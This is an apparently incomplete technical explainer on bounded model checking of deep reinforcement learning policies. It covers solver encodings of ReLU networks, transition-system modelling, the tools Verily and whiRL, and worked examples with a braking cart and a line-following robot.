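# Bounded model checking of deep reinforcement learning agents by unrolling policy networks

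## What the method checks and where it came from

Bounded model checking automatically finds errors in systems that run in steps. An engineer describes the system and a requirement as logical formulas and picks a number k. A solver then searches for a run of at most k steps that breaks the requirement. If such a run exists, the solver returns it state by state. If none exists, this proves that the requirement holds for all runs of up to k steps, but longer runs may still break it. The method began in 1999 as a way to check circuits. Researchers later applied it to machine-learned controllers and, since 2019, to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

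### The loop and the network inside it

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each step and takes an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule that maps states to actions is the agent's policy, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network, the policy network, computes it. After training, the reward no longer matters. The agent chooses an action based on the current state, that action helps determine the next state, and the cycle repeats. Some trained networks output a probability for each action. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that deployed agents in computer networking mostly take the most probable action, so the same state always leads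 to the same choice.

A policy network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network. For the inputs (1, 1), one hidden unit has the sum 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and another has the sum −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0.

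The method can be followed by hand with an even smaller controller. A cart rolls towards a wall. Its state is two whole numbers, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per step. The policy network has a single unit, y = ReLU(2v − d). If y is positive, meaning the wall is less than two steps away at the current speed, the cart brakes, which reduces its speed by 1. Otherwise it coasts. It then moves forward one step at the resulting speed. Suppose it starts 8 metres away at speed 4.

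| Decision | d | v | y | Action | Next d | Next v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | coast | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | brake | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | brake | −1 | 2 |

The third decision takes the cart through the wall, although braking was the best action available. The mistake was the first decision, which left the cart 4 metres from the wall and would pass any check that covered only one step. If the cart had braked from the start, it would have stopped 2 metres short of the wall. Trained policies can fail in the same way. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run.

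### Checking one decision

Tools for verifying neural networks take a query with three parts: a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. They check whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q. Engineers normally write Q as the negation of the requirement they want to verify. An answer of UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that P allows, even if there are infinitely many. An answer of SAT comes with a concrete input that breaks the requirement.

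One requirement for the cart is that it brakes whenever the wall is less than two steps' travel away. Here P is d < 2v, Q is y ≤ 0, and the answer is UNSAT, so the requirement always holds, but the cart still crashes. A second requirement, that at speed 4 the cart brakes whenever it is within 10 metres of the wall, gives SAT, with d = 8 as one counterexample. This query exposes the fault, but an engineer could choose 10 metres only by first working out stopping distances, which means reasoning about later steps by hand.

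Many of the tools that answer such queries are SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true-or-false variables that makes a formula true. An SMT solver also accepts formulas containing arithmetic statements such as x + y < 10. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) describes how these solvers usually work. The solver first treats each arithmetic statement as a true-or-false variable, and its SAT component proposes which statements should be true. An arithmetic component then checks whether those statements can all hold at once. If they can't, the solver adds a constraint that rules out that combination and resumes the search.

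ReLU fits this scheme because it can be written as two cases. If z is the sum going into the unit and y is its output, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. In the cart's first query, z is 2v − d. In the first case, y equals 2v − d, which is positive under P, and this contradicts Q. The second case requires 2v − d ≤ 0, which contradicts P. Both cases fail, so the query is UNSAT. In a larger network, each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations of cases.

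### From one decision to a run

To reason about runs, the engineer has to describe the environment as well as the network. The standard description is a transition system, which has four parts:

- the set of states S;
- the initial states I, in which a run may begin;
- the transition relation T, where T(x, x′) is true if state x′ can follow state x in one step;
- the bad states B, which violate the requirement.

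Eliyahu and colleagues take the states to be the possible inputs of the policy network. T then has to cover both the action the network computes and the environment's response to it. Each state of the cart has exactly one next state. For an agent that sets the sending rate of an internet connection, each state has many, because the same rate can lead to different delays and losses depending on the other traffic. Whether a state is bad can also depend on the action the network chooses in it. For the cart, the state with d = 1 and v = 3 is bad because the chosen action carries the cart into the wall.

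Requirements on runs are of two kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A finite recording of the lift doing so is enough to refute the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a person who calls the lift eventually gets one. Only an infinite run can refute this, such as one in which the lift shuttles between two other floors forever, because after any finite wait the lift might still arrive.

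Model checking tests whether a transition system satisfies such properties. If the system has finitely many states, an algorithm can search the graph of states and transitions directly, in time polynomial in the graph's size. The graph is infinite for a policy network with continuous inputs, and even for digital circuits it is often far too large to write out.

### From circuits to learned controllers

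Circuit designers met this obstacle first. In the 1990s they stored large sets of circuit states compactly in binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent true-or-false functions. Biere (2003) reports that several major hardware companies made the technique part of their quality assurance. But BDDs can grow exponentially, and the technique could run out of memory. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* to search only the runs of a fixed length k, instead of all runs at once. They wrote these runs as one formula, gave it to a SAT solver, and raised k if the solver found no solution.

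Their first example is a register of three bits. Each shift moves the bits one place along and should feed in a 0, so that after three shifts the register is empty. The authors planted an error, a 1 in place of the 0, and then checked whether the register always empties eventually, which is a liveness property. For two shifts the formula begins

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂)

where each x stands for the three bits at one moment and ∧ means "and". Two more conditions follow: no state is empty, and the last state can lead back to one of the three. The second condition is what lets a finite formula describe an infinite run, because a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat for ever. The formula has a solution in which all bits are 1 throughout, and that solution is the counterexample.

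Because k is raised one step at a time, the first counterexample found is also a shortest one. The gain over BDDs could be large. On a 16-bit multiplier, the standard BDD-based checker ran for more than seventeen hours on the eighth output bit without finishing, and an improved version needed over a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. With the SAT-based solver PROVE, Biere and colleagues checked all sixteen bits in 1,066 seconds. However, if no violation exists and the length of the longest relevant run is unknown, the procedure keeps raising k without end. For one circuit, which managed access to a shared resource, they had no such limit and could report only that no counterexample existed at k = 5 or k = 10. The method also spread to software, and *Bounded Model Checking*, a project page at Johannes Kepler University, lists a 2018 award from the Computer Aided Verification conference for the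 work on both hardware and software.

In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues applied the idea to a learned controller for the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a rail to keep a loosely attached pole upright. A network with two hidden layers takes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and outputs a force on the cart. Both the network and the pole's motion were hard for a solver to handle, because the network used sigmoid units, which contain exponentials, instead of ReLUs, and the motion involves sines and cosines. They used iSAT3, one of the few SMT solvers that could handle such functions, and extended it with routines specific to this problem, but still managed only fairly short runs and very basic properties. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) cites their results as a sign that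 the problem was already challenging at 26 nodes.

Piecewise-linear networks offered an easier target. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, presented a tool named Verily that posed bounded model checking queries to Marabou, an SMT-based engine built for networks with units such as ReLU. They called it, to the best of their knowledge, the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. The cart-pole work is four years older, but its authors leave out how their network was trained, so the two do not clearly conflict. Verily's authors tried it on three published systems:

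- **DeepRM**, which schedules jobs in a computing cluster, met one of four requirements: with all resources free and one large job waiting, it always schedules that job. It failed the other three. With the cluster full and five small jobs waiting, for instance, some inputs led it to do something other than wait.
- **Pensieve**, which picks the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video, failed both of its requirements. With a well-filled buffer and fast recent downloads it should choose high definition, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest resolution.
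- **Custard**, which controls the sending rate of an internet connection, passed. The question was whether it could stay for ever at a rate well below the capacity of an otherwise empty link, and Marabou found no state in which that happens. The check used a retrained copy of the network with ReLUs, because Marabou did not support the original activation function.

Kazak and colleagues warn that some of these systems have rules that override the network when its output makes no sense, so a counterexample for the network does not necessarily mean the whole system would fail.

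These results establish less about runs than the formulas suggest. Three of the four authors, Yafim Kazak, Guy Katz and Michael Schapira, returned to the subject in 2021 with Tomer Eliyahu. They remarked that the 2019 checks covered only paths and cycles of minimal length and so amounted to ordinary verification of a single decision. The case studies support this. The DeepRM and Pensieve requirements describe a situation and restrict the network's output in that same situation. The Custard query looks for a state that leads straight back to itself, so checking it requires only one evaluation of the network.

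The 2021 tool, whiRL, kept Marabou as its engine but placed k copies of the policy network in one query, linked through the transition relation, so it could look for failures that take several decisions to develop. It was run on Aurora, another congestion controller, at depths up to 10. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) built on this design with whiRL 2.0, and *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) adopted the same scheme of raising k from 1. *Bounded Model Checking of Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2020) judged the SMT solvers Z3 and Reluplex poorly suited to the task and proposed computing with a symbolic representation of the network instead.

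Zangooei and colleagues widen the check in a different way. They compare the policy's action in one state with its action in a slightly altered state, over whole ranges of states, to see whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the action. Several of whiRL's properties let measurements such as packet loss or download time vary over wide ranges, so Zangooei and colleagues are somewhat too narrow in describing whiRL as limited to properties around fixed input points. But whiRL does need a person to pick the situation and the forbidden action.

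Most tools still examine one decision at a time. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues divides the field into step-wise verification, which checks a single evaluation of the policy, and multi-step verification, which checks the policy and its environment together over time. It calls the step-wise tools the most mature class and places Marabou among them. Its comparison table has only three multi-step entries, none of them a bounded model checker, and it cites neither Verily nor whiRL. By the survey's definitions, whiRL is a multi-step method, although it works by running a step-wise tool on a larger network. The survey identifies the computation needed to reason over whole runs as the main bottleneck for multi-step methods, and it found no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

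## Describing the agent, its environment and the property as constraints

A solver can search for a bad run only after an engineer has written the agent, its environment and the property as constraints. Eliyahu and colleagues advise keeping to linear and piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or" and "not", because almost all network verifiers accept nothing else. The cart that rolls towards a wall fits this format. With a prime marking the value at the next step, its transition constraint is

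y = ReLU(2v − d) ∧ [(y > 0 ∧ v′ = v − 1) ∨ (y ≤ 0 ∧ v′ = v)] ∧ d′ = d − v′

The initial condition is d = 8 ∧ v = 4, and a state is bad if d′ < 0. Real agents rarely translate so directly into constraints, and the engineer's choices in encoding them affect what SAT and UNSAT mean.

### What a state contains

The simplest state is the list of network inputs, each with a lower and upper bound. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds the network's output to the list so that a state can count as bad because of the action chosen in it. A state of this kind needs no model of the sensors. It also covers every hidden condition that could produce the same inputs, as Zangooei and colleagues point out for their single-decision checks.

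The network's inputs sometimes leave out something that affects later steps. Suppose the cart's track can be wet, which weakens the brakes, and the network has no sensor for it. The engineer can add a variable for wetness that affects the motion but is not an input to the network. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the state small and allow either weak or strong braking at each step, regardless of the step before. This is easier to write, but it allows runs in which the track switches between wet and dry from one step to the next. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) takes the first approach. Its environment has its own state, an observation function computes what each agent sees of that state, and the policy acts on the observation. This requires more variables per step and an accurate model of the observations.

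Many agents receive a sliding window of recent measurements. The video streamer Pensieve, for example, receives the throughput and download time of the last several pieces of video. Consecutive windows overlap, so the transition constraint must require the next window to be the old one shifted by one place, with one new measurement at the end.

In the cart example, if the sensor reports the previous distance p and the current distance d, the speed is p − d and the network becomes ReLU(2p − 3d). The crash is the sequence of windows (12, 8), (8, 4), (4, 1), (1, −1). Without the agreement constraint, the solver could jump from (12, 8) to (4, 1) and report a crash that cannot happen. The constraint also shrinks the search. For one measurement, k windows of length t contain k·t numbers, but only t + k − 1 of them are free, so five windows of length ten have 14 free numbers instead of 50.

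### Where a run may begin

Eliyahu and colleagues let the congestion controller Aurora start in any state, because such a controller has to handle any traffic. For Pensieve, they restricted the initial state to the start of a video, with one piece already downloaded at the default quality and zeros in the rest of the history.

A larger set of initial states makes an UNSAT answer stronger, but it can also produce many SAT answers that are uninformative about the policy because no controller could prevent the crash. A cart at speed v that brakes at every step still travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres, so it will crash if the wall is closer than that. If every state is allowed as a start, the solver may well return d = 1, v = 3, where even constant braking needs 3 metres. A fairer test starts only from states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. This constraint is not linear, but for speeds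 1 to 4 it can be written as four cases, with minimum distances of 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres. The start at d = 8, v = 4 satisfies it, so the crash from there is due to the policy.

### Transitions when the environment is only partly known

Engineers can write the transitions exactly for some systems. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) tested bounded model checking on controllers with two state variables and affine transition functions, in which each next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus a constant. Nobody can write such a formula for the traffic on an internet link. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality among the field's open problems, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated.

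Engineers usually over-approximate the environment, ruling out a transition only if it is certainly impossible. Every real run is then also a run of the model, so if the solver returns UNSAT, meaning that no run of the model is bad, no real run is bad either. If it returns SAT, the bad run it finds may be spurious, meaning that it contains a transition that never happens in reality. The run must therefore be checked against the real system.

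If a model allows only real transitions but not all of them, every trace it yields is genuine, but an UNSAT result does not rule out violations in the runs the model omits.

Both errors can come from the same pair of models. Suppose the cart starts 5 metres from the wall at speed 2. With reliable brakes, it coasts to 3 metres, brakes, and eventually stops 1 metre from the wall. If the brakes can slip, so that braking lowers the speed by either 1 or 0, the cart can go from 5 metres to 3, to 1 and through the wall in three decisions.

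| Real brakes | Brakes in the model | Answer at depth 3 | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| never slip | never slip | UNSAT | correct |
| never slip | may slip | SAT | spurious trace |
| may slip | never slip | UNSAT | misses a real crash |
| may slip | may slip | SAT | real crash |

The case in the second row wastes some of an engineer's time, while the case in the third can lead to the loss of a cart, so practitioners prefer a model that allows too much to one that allows too little. This works only up to a point, because a model that allows almost anything will produce a bad run for almost any policy.

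Over-approximation can also simplify a query. whiRL 2.0 lets the user mark inputs as irrelevant to a property and drop them from the query, so that one abstract state stands for many real ones. If the property holds for the abstract system, it also holds for the original. If the tool finds a spurious counterexample, it returns to the original query.

Omissions usually have practical causes. Pensieve's throughput and download-time inputs depend on each other because their product is the size of the piece of video. Marabou could not handle a product of two variables, so Kazak and colleagues ran 160 queries for each property, each with fixed download times and a realistic range of throughputs. These queries found many counterexamples, but even if all 160 queries for a property had returned UNSAT, the property would still have been unproved for every other download history.

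The transition constraint can also include hand-written rules that override the network, as Eliyahu and colleagues suggest. The check would then cover the whole controller, not just the network.

### Fitting the policy to the solver

A policy with discrete actions usually has one output per action and takes the action with the largest output. Solvers handle inequalities but not "the largest" directly, so Zangooei and colleagues express the choice of action i by requiring L_j ≤ L_i for every other action j, where L_j is the output for action j. A policy with six actions needs five of these inequalities for each choice.

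If two outputs tie for the largest, both actions satisfy the inequalities, but the deployed program picks one by a fixed rule. The encoding therefore over-approximates the policy. An UNSAT result is still valid, but a trace that depends on a tie may be spurious. Zangooei and colleagues call their encoding logically exact, which is true except at ties.

Strict inequalities would be worse. Suppose the cart's network outputs 0 for coasting and 2v − d for braking. In the initial state, d = 8 and v = 4, so both outputs are 0, and the cart's rule for ties is to coast. With ≤, the solver may choose either action, and it finds the crash by coasting. With <, neither action is allowed, so no run can leave the initial state, and the solver returns UNSAT even though the cart hits the wall. An engineer can catch this kind of mistake by removing the bad-state condition and solving again. If the answer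 is still UNSAT, the remaining constraints contradict each other, and the first UNSAT doesn't show that the cart is safe.

Other policies sample actions from probabilities that the network computes. Eliyahu and colleagues could handle only deterministic policies, so they trained versions of Pensieve and DeepRM that always take the same action in a given state. For Pensieve, this is the action with the highest output. A proof applies to the deployed agent if it chooses actions the same way, but not if it still samples them, because it will then sometimes take an action that the check never considered.

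A counterexample found in the deterministic copy is also possible for the sampling agent. With m actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/m, so the sampling agent repeats a trace of k decisions with probability at least (1/m)^k, provided the environment reacts as in the trace. However, Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck, so a loop in the deterministic copy may be an artefact that the original agent would escape.

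*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the probabilities and computes an upper bound on the chance of failure, rather than checking whether any bad run exists. For continuous actions, Zangooei and colleagues check the mean of the agent's action distribution. Their result applies to that mean, and individual sampled actions can be far from it.

Replacing the activation function changes more. Aurora's original network, like Custard's, used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped function, and Eliyahu and colleagues likewise retrained it with ReLUs. Both retrained networks earned rewards similar to those of the originals, but similar rewards are weak evidence of similar behaviour. In the whiRL 2.0 work, Amir, Schapira and Katz trained several copies of Aurora on the same data to about the same reward and found that they failed under different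 conditions. In some copies, failure depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest values in the recent history, and in others on the values themselves. A proof about the ReLU network therefore applies only to that network, and the clean solution is to deploy the ReLU version.

Curved dynamics allow a more careful treatment. Hosseini and colleagues assume that the whole system is piecewise-linear or that linear pieces can approximate it, and they note that the approximation can be as precise as desired. To keep UNSAT trustworthy, however, the pieces must enclose the curve. Suppose air resistance on the cart depends on v², with v between 0 and 4. The engineer introduces a new variable s in place of v² and requires

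4v − 4 ≤ s ≤ 4v

The upper line joins the curve's two end points and the lower line touches the curve at v = 2, so the true value always lies between them. The gap is 4 everywhere. Splitting the range at v = 2 and drawing new lines for each half cuts the gap to 1, but adds a case for the solver to check at every step. A single line through the middle, such as s = 4v − 2, would take less computation, but it would be wrong at almost every speed, so neither SAT nor UNSAT would prove anything about the real cart.

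### Stating the property and negating it

The simplest property forbids a state, such as the cart being beyond the wall. Others forbid a decision in a state, such as coasting at speed 4 with the wall 8 metres away. A third type forbids a long series of bad choices where a single one is tolerable. For example, one piece of video in low quality hardly matters, but Pensieve should not stream a whole video that way over a fast connection. Eliyahu and colleagues write such a property with a condition G for good states and search for a run in which G fails at every step from some step l to step k. The engineer chooses the length of this series.

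The query contains the negation of the property, because the solver searches for a violation. A requirement of the form "if A, then B" becomes "A and not B", and "always A" becomes "not A at some step". The tool Reinfier lets the user state the property without negating it. An example script in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) states that the output is at least −2 at all k steps. The matching violation is an output below −2 at one or more steps. A user who negated the condition at each step but still joined the steps with "and" would be searching for a run in which every step is bad. In the cart's run from 8 metres only the third step is bad, so this query would return UNSAT and miss the crash.

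A wrong negation has even reached print. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with three outputs: y₀ for forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. With an obstacle straight ahead, it must never choose forward. By their definition, a policy violates the property if some input leads to an output in the unsafe set, and they give that set as

max(y₁, y₂) > y₀

This is the safe case, in which the robot turns. The check would report a violation for outputs of (1, 3, 2), which make the robot turn left, and none for (3, 1, 2), which drive it into the obstacle. The unsafe set should be y₀ ≥ y₁ ∧ y₀ ≥ y₂. The survey describes the violation correctly in the sentence after the formula, so the slip is in the example and not in the theory. A solver cannot detect such a slip, but evaluating the condition by hand on one safe output and one unsafe output would reveal it.

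### DeepRM, a scheduler checked at depth 1

Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built DeepRM to decide which waiting jobs a computing cluster should start. Its input is a set of images showing how much processor time and memory are allocated to running jobs over the next 20 time steps, and how much each of the first ten waiting jobs needs. The input also includes a count of the jobs behind those ten. The network has one hidden layer of 20 units and 89,451 parameters, which implies 4,460 inputs. It outputs a probability for each of eleven actions, which are starting one of the ten jobs or waiting.

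The images make the state awkward to describe. Each job has its own colour, and the colour is part of the input, so infinitely many inputs describe a processor that is half in use. Kazak and colleagues handled this by bounding the values. They found that changing only the colours could cause the network to make a bad decision. If the real scheduler takes its colours from a fixed palette, a counterexample that uses any other colour is spurious.

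The transition constraint in whiRL has the opposite weakness. As Eliyahu and colleagues describe it, the queue stays the same after the scheduler waits, whereas in the original system waiting lets time advance and new jobs can arrive. A check over several steps would therefore miss runs with new arrivals. The problem does not arise at depth 1, because the query contains one decision and no transition.

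All four properties concern a cluster with 10 processor units and 10 memory units. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps.

| Property | Cluster in use | Waiting jobs | Bad decision | Answer at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | five small | wait | SAT |
| 2 | 0% | one large | wait | UNSAT |
| 3 | 100% | five small | anything but wait | SAT |
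| 4 | 100% | five large | anything but wait | SAT |

The answers for properties 1 and 2 correct what seems to be a numbering error in the whiRL paper. Its results list property 1 as the one that holds, but the explanation describes property 2, scheduling a single large job when all resources are free. The corrected answers match the 2019 results of Kazak and colleagues for the same four requirements. Each check took whiRL a few seconds.

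The three failures are not equally serious. Under property 1, five small jobs wait for at least one step although half the cluster is free. In the simulator of Mao and colleagues, violations of properties 3 and 4 break the stated rules but do not overload the cluster. Choosing a job that does not fit has the same effect as waiting, and a job that will fit later gets the first free slot. A cluster without these safeguards might behave differently.

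All four answers also concern jobs unlike those in the training workload that Mao and colleagues describe. In that workload, every job needs 25–50% of one resource and 5–10% of the other, and none lasts longer than 15 steps. The small jobs in the properties need 10% of each resource, and the large ones need 100% of both for 20 steps. These are sensible cases to check if an operator's users may submit anything. An operator whose jobs all resemble the training workload would learn more from properties restricted to such jobs.

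## Building the k-step query from copies of the network

Once the agent, the environment and the property are constraints, an engineer can state the whole search as one formula. For a run with k decisions it is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, a₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

where aᵢ = N(sᵢ) for every i from 0 to k − 1. Such a run passes through k + 1 states, s₀ to sₖ. I(s₀) requires the first one to be an initial state. Each T requires the next state to be one that the environment can produce from the current state and action. The final bracket, in which ∨ means "or", requires at least one later state to be bad. The solver looks for values of all the states and actions that satisfy everything at once. If the environment can respond in several ways, the solver chooses the response too, so one unlucky sequence of responses is enough for SAT.

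In the earlier notation T(x, x′), the transition relation covered the network and the environment together. With the action as a separate argument, the trained agent appears only in the equations aᵢ = N(sᵢ). Without them, the actions would be unconstrained, and SAT would show only that some sequence of actions leads to a bad state. That is true of almost any system, including the cart from the earlier sections, which can always coast into the wall.

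The bracket leaves out B(s₀) because the policy makes no decision before s₀. A separate query, I(s₀) ∧ B(s₀), checks whether an initial state can be bad and doesn't involve the network.

Eliyahu and colleagues number the states x₁ to xₖ instead. Their formula also has k copies of the network but only k − 1 transitions, because no state follows the network's decision in xₖ. The last copy lets B refer to the action in xₖ as well as the state, which is useful for properties about decisions but unnecessary for properties about states alone. The cart goes through the wall on its third decision. With states s₀ to sₖ and "d < 0" as the bad condition, the search finds the crash at k = 3. With states x₁ to xₖ and the same condition, the crash state is x₄, so the search needs k = 4 unless the engineer rewrites the condition to cover a state together with its action. Two papers can therefore report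 depths that differ by one for the same failure.

### Separate variables, shared weights

Each step of the query needs its own variables for the state, the action, and the value of every unit in the network, because a formula can't overwrite a variable as a simulator does. A simulator can run s = s + a repeatedly, updating s each time, but in a formula the same line is an equation that holds only when a = 0.

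The network's weights are constant during verification, so the query uses the same weights in all k copies. The neuron values can differ between copies, and transition constraints link them by relating the state and action of one copy to the input of the next.

Hosseini and colleagues build the constraints recursively. For step t, their procedure first builds the constraints through step t − 1, then adds fresh variables for step t and one constraint that ties them to the previous step. At t = 0 it adds only the initial condition. The same scheme handles agents with memory, such as recurrent networks, which whiRL does not support. Each copy of the network passes its memory to the next, along with the state of the environment.

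It is easy to misnumber the inputs when linking copies of the network. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate their method with a two-input network, so three copies have six inputs, x₁ to x₆. From one step to the next, each input should rise by at most ½ if the last output was positive and fall by at most ½ otherwise. The formula should therefore link x₁ to x₃ and x₂ to x₄, then x₃ to x₅ and x₄ to x₆. The printed formula instead links x₁ to x₂, which are inputs of the same copy, and x₂ to x₃. This rules out some genuine runs and leaves the third copy unconnected to the others. Yang and colleagues give nearly the same example in the script language of their tool Reinfier and correctly link x[i] to x[i+1], where x[i] stands for all the inputs at step i. Numbering inputs by step first and by input second avoids the problem.

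Even with the right links, the whiRL example doesn't need three copies, because it doesn't restrict the first state and an output of 10 or more is bad at any step. If the third decision of some run were bad, another run could start in the state where it happened, and a query with one copy would find it. More copies can change the answer only if the initial states are restricted, as in the Reinfier script, or if a violation takes several steps.

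### A controller that corrects too strongly

A second small controller shows a complete query. A robot follows a painted line, and s is its sideways distance from the line in centimetres, positive to the right and negative to the left. The policy network has two ReLUs and chooses a sideways correction:

a = −2.5·ReLU(s) + 2.5·ReLU(−s)

The new position is s′ = s + a. The robot starts within 1 cm of the line, and its sensor loses the line at a distance of 3 cm or more.

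The robot's correction always points toward the line, so any check of a single decision would be reassuring. But the correction is two and a half times as large as the error, so the robot crosses the line and ends up one and a half times as far away on the other side.

For k = 3, with pᵢ and qᵢ as the outputs of the two ReLUs in each copy, the full set of constraints is:

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
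| Initial state | −1 ≤ s₀ ≤ 1 |
| First copy | p₀ = ReLU(s₀), q₀ = ReLU(−s₀), a₀ = −2.5p₀ + 2.5q₀ |
| First transition | s₁ = s₀ + a₀ |
| Second copy | p₁ = ReLU(s₁), q₁ = ReLU(−s₁), a₁ = −2.5p₁ + 2.5q₁ |
| Second transition | s₂ = s₁ + a₁ |
| Third copy | p₂ = ReLU(s₂), q₂ = ReLU(−s₂), a₂ = −2.5p₂ + 2.5q₂ |
| Third transition | s₃ = s₂ + a₂ |
| Bad state | s₁ ≤ −3 ∨ s₁ ≥ 3 ∨ s₂ ≤ −3 ∨ s₂ ≥ 3 ∨ s₃ ≤ −3 ∨ s₃ ≥ 3 |

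The query for k = 1 keeps the first three rows and the two conditions on s₁. The query for k = 2 adds the next two rows and the conditions on s₂.

Two cases settle all three queries. If s ≥ 0, then p = s and q = 0, so a = −2.5s and s′ = −1.5s. If s ≤ 0, then p = 0 and q = −s, so again a = −2.5s and s′ = −1.5s. Each decision multiplies the distance from the line by 1.5. From a start within 1 cm, the robot is at most 1.5 cm away after one decision and 2.25 cm after two, so the first two queries are UNSAT. After three it can be 3.375 cm away, and the third query is SAT:

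| Decision | s | p | q | a | Next s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | −5.625 | −3.375 |

A solver might return a different run, because any start at least 8/9 cm from the line, on either side, takes the robot to 3 cm or beyond by the third decision.

### Two encodings of ReLU

The table above uses ReLU, y = max(0, x), as a basic constraint. Some solvers, including Marabou, accept it in this form and split it into its two cases when necessary.

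An engineer can also write the query as a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear and every variable is either a real number or an integer. Zangooei and colleagues do this for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser and one of their three solvers. In this form the engineer adds a variable δ, which can only be 0 or 1, and needs to know a lower bound l and an upper bound u on x. If l < 0 < u, four inequalities replace the ReLU:

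y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then implies x ≥ 0. With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ x then implies x ≤ 0. The remaining inequality in each case only repeats a bound that x already satisfies. If the bounds show that x never changes sign, δ is unnecessary, because y = x if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 if u ≤ 0.

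Hosseini and colleagues give a shorter version that replaces the last two inequalities with y = δx. It describes the same function, but δx is a product of two variables, so a linear program needs the version with bounds.

For the robot, each copy has two such switches, δᵢ for pᵢ and εᵢ for qᵢ. The lower limits are the same in every copy: pᵢ ≥ 0, pᵢ ≥ sᵢ, qᵢ ≥ 0 and qᵢ ≥ −sᵢ. The upper limits use the largest distance possible at each step.

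| Copy | Range of s | Upper limits on p | Upper limits on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 to 1 | p₀ ≤ δ₀, p₀ ≤ s₀ + (1 − δ₀) | q₀ ≤ ε₀, q₀ ≤ −s₀ + (1 − ε₀) |
| Second | −1.5 to 1.5 | p₁ ≤ 1.5δ₁, p₁ ≤ s₁ + 1.5(1 − δ₁) | q₁ ≤ 1.5ε₁, q₁ ≤ −s₁ + 1.5(1 − ε₁) |
| Third | −2.25 to 2.25 | p₂ ≤ 2.25δ₂, p₂ ≤ s₂ + 2.25(1 − δ₂) | q₂ ≤ 2.25ε₂, q₂ ≤ −s₂ + 2.25(1 − ε₂) |

Each of the six alternatives in the bad-state condition also gets a 0-or-1 switch variable β, and at least one β must be 1. For "s₃ ≥ 3", the constraint s₃ ≥ 3 − 6.375(1 − β) enforces the alternative if β = 1. If β = 0, it requires only s₃ ≥ −3.375, which always holds.

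All copies of the network should use the same weights, but reusing the first copy's input bounds for later copies is a serious mistake. Suppose all three copies use the first copy's range, −1 to 1. The inequalities then force s₁ and s₂ into that range, so s₃ can't exceed 1.5 in magnitude and the query returns UNSAT. The query therefore misses the failure, and increasing k won't reveal it.

Bounds that are too wide do not cause this problem. Interval arithmetic is a simple way to compute them, taking the worst case of each term separately. With p₀ and q₀ each between 0 and 1, it puts a₀ between −2.5 and 2.5, and so s₁ between −3.5 and 3.5. The true range of s₁ is only −1.5 to 1.5, because p₀ and q₀ are never both positive and the correction always opposes the error. For the next step, interval arithmetic gives −12.25 to 12.25. The encoding is still exact with these ranges as long as every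 switch is 0 or 1.

Solvers often get a first estimate by temporarily letting the switches take fractional values. In that relaxed form, y can be as large as u(x − l)/(u − l). At s₁ = 0 the true value of p₁ is 0, but the relaxed limit is 0.75 with the tight range and 1.75 with the wide one, so the wide range leaves the solver more false possibilities to eliminate.

### One query or one per step

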